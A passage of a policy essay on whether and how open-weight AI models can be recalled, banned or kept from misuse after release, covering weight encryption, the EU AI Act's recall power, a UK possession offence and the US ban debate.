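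The developer could make this harder by storing the weights in a secret format that only its own program can read. Henderson and Lemley expect that users would work out the format and write a compatible program. Encrypting the weights would be a stronger measure, but Tse and colleagues found that nobody has yet shown it works on a frontier model. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone who controls the computer may be able to save a decrypted copy. Special hardware could prevent this, but people could then run the model only on machines that have it.

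Researchers have also tried to make weights resist harmful retraining. Henderson worked on one such method, called "self-destructing models", which increases the resources needed to adapt a model for harmful purposes. The models do not delete themselves or expire, and Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited resources could still succeed.

### The European Commission's power to order a recall

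Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider promises during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding.

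The power took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provider of a hosted model could comply within hours by switching it off for European users. The provider of an open-weight model could remove its own download page, shut down any service it runs, and ask Hugging Face and other hubs to remove mirrors. It could also contact commercial hosts and anyone who registered to download the model, and publish a warning with a link to a safer version.

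Private copies would still work after these steps, and the Act has no provision for this situation. Because the fine depends on intent or negligence, a provider would have a good argument against being fined for copies beyond its control if it had taken every available step, but not if it had left its own download page up.

It may also be unclear who should receive the order. Stability and Runway both helped to create Stable Diffusion 1.5, but volunteers now host it. A request to the original provider would not by itself oblige an anonymous uploader to act.

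Gagnon and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has indicated that it intends to force companies to delete models trained on improper data, but could not say how the agency would treat a model that a company had already released openly. The company could delete its own copies but not those held by others.

### Laws against holding a copy

A government can also make it illegal to keep certain models, which puts the duty on the people who have them. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

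The offence covers tools made or adapted for abuse. It would probably not apply to an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Runway released it as a general-purpose model, but it would apply to a derivative that an offender had trained on abuse images. The offence is aimed at files like the custom models that the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found on a dark-web forum.

Police cannot search every computer for such files, so many holders will escape detection. But if police seize a suspect's computer for another reason, they could bring a charge over the model even if they find no images made with it. The law also gives hubs and hobbyists a strong reason not to keep these derivatives. It is not intended to move lawful users away from 1.5, and does little to do so.

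Liability for keeping files can be very effective against a company with money and a known address. Jewitt and colleagues report that an American court ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was lawful but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The dispute was about books, but a company facing similar liability for keeping a banned model would have good reason to delete it.

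### The American debate over bans

In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban on open-weight models but favoured mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models.

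MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on such models but wants the government to test them and ban any that fail. MacCarthy argues that most people download a model from a hub such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. A ban would therefore leave a dangerous model available only underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it.

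MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments ban child abuse imagery even though some offenders ignore the law. But MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and servers are a real gap, and hopes the United States and China can cooperate to close it.

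The founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, takes a more sceptical view in *Responsibility follows control*. The essay accepts that release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a dangerous model. But it would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban that only moved downloads to another country would fail this test. Otherwise, the essay would put duties on whoever controls each step, with hubs checking where files came from and companies limiting what their AI products can do.

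Both sides can cite Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main hubs kept hosting copies after Runway removed the model. A legal ban would have applied to those hubs too, so the failure of a voluntary takedown is weak evidence that a ban would fail. But MacCarthy is wrong to suggest that people need a major hub or cloud company, because they can share a 4 GB model directly and run it at home. Offenders already exchange files over networks that investigators cannot monitor.

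A ban would have more effect on a very large model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because few people can afford to run it without using a company that the government can identify. Small models are much harder to control this way, and developers keep making them more capable.

The effect of a ban also depends on its timing. If the government tests a model and blocks its release, there may be no public copies to find. If it bans the model two years after release, lawful companies will have built products on it. They would have to pay for a replacement and test it, while someone willing to break the law could keep using a private copy.
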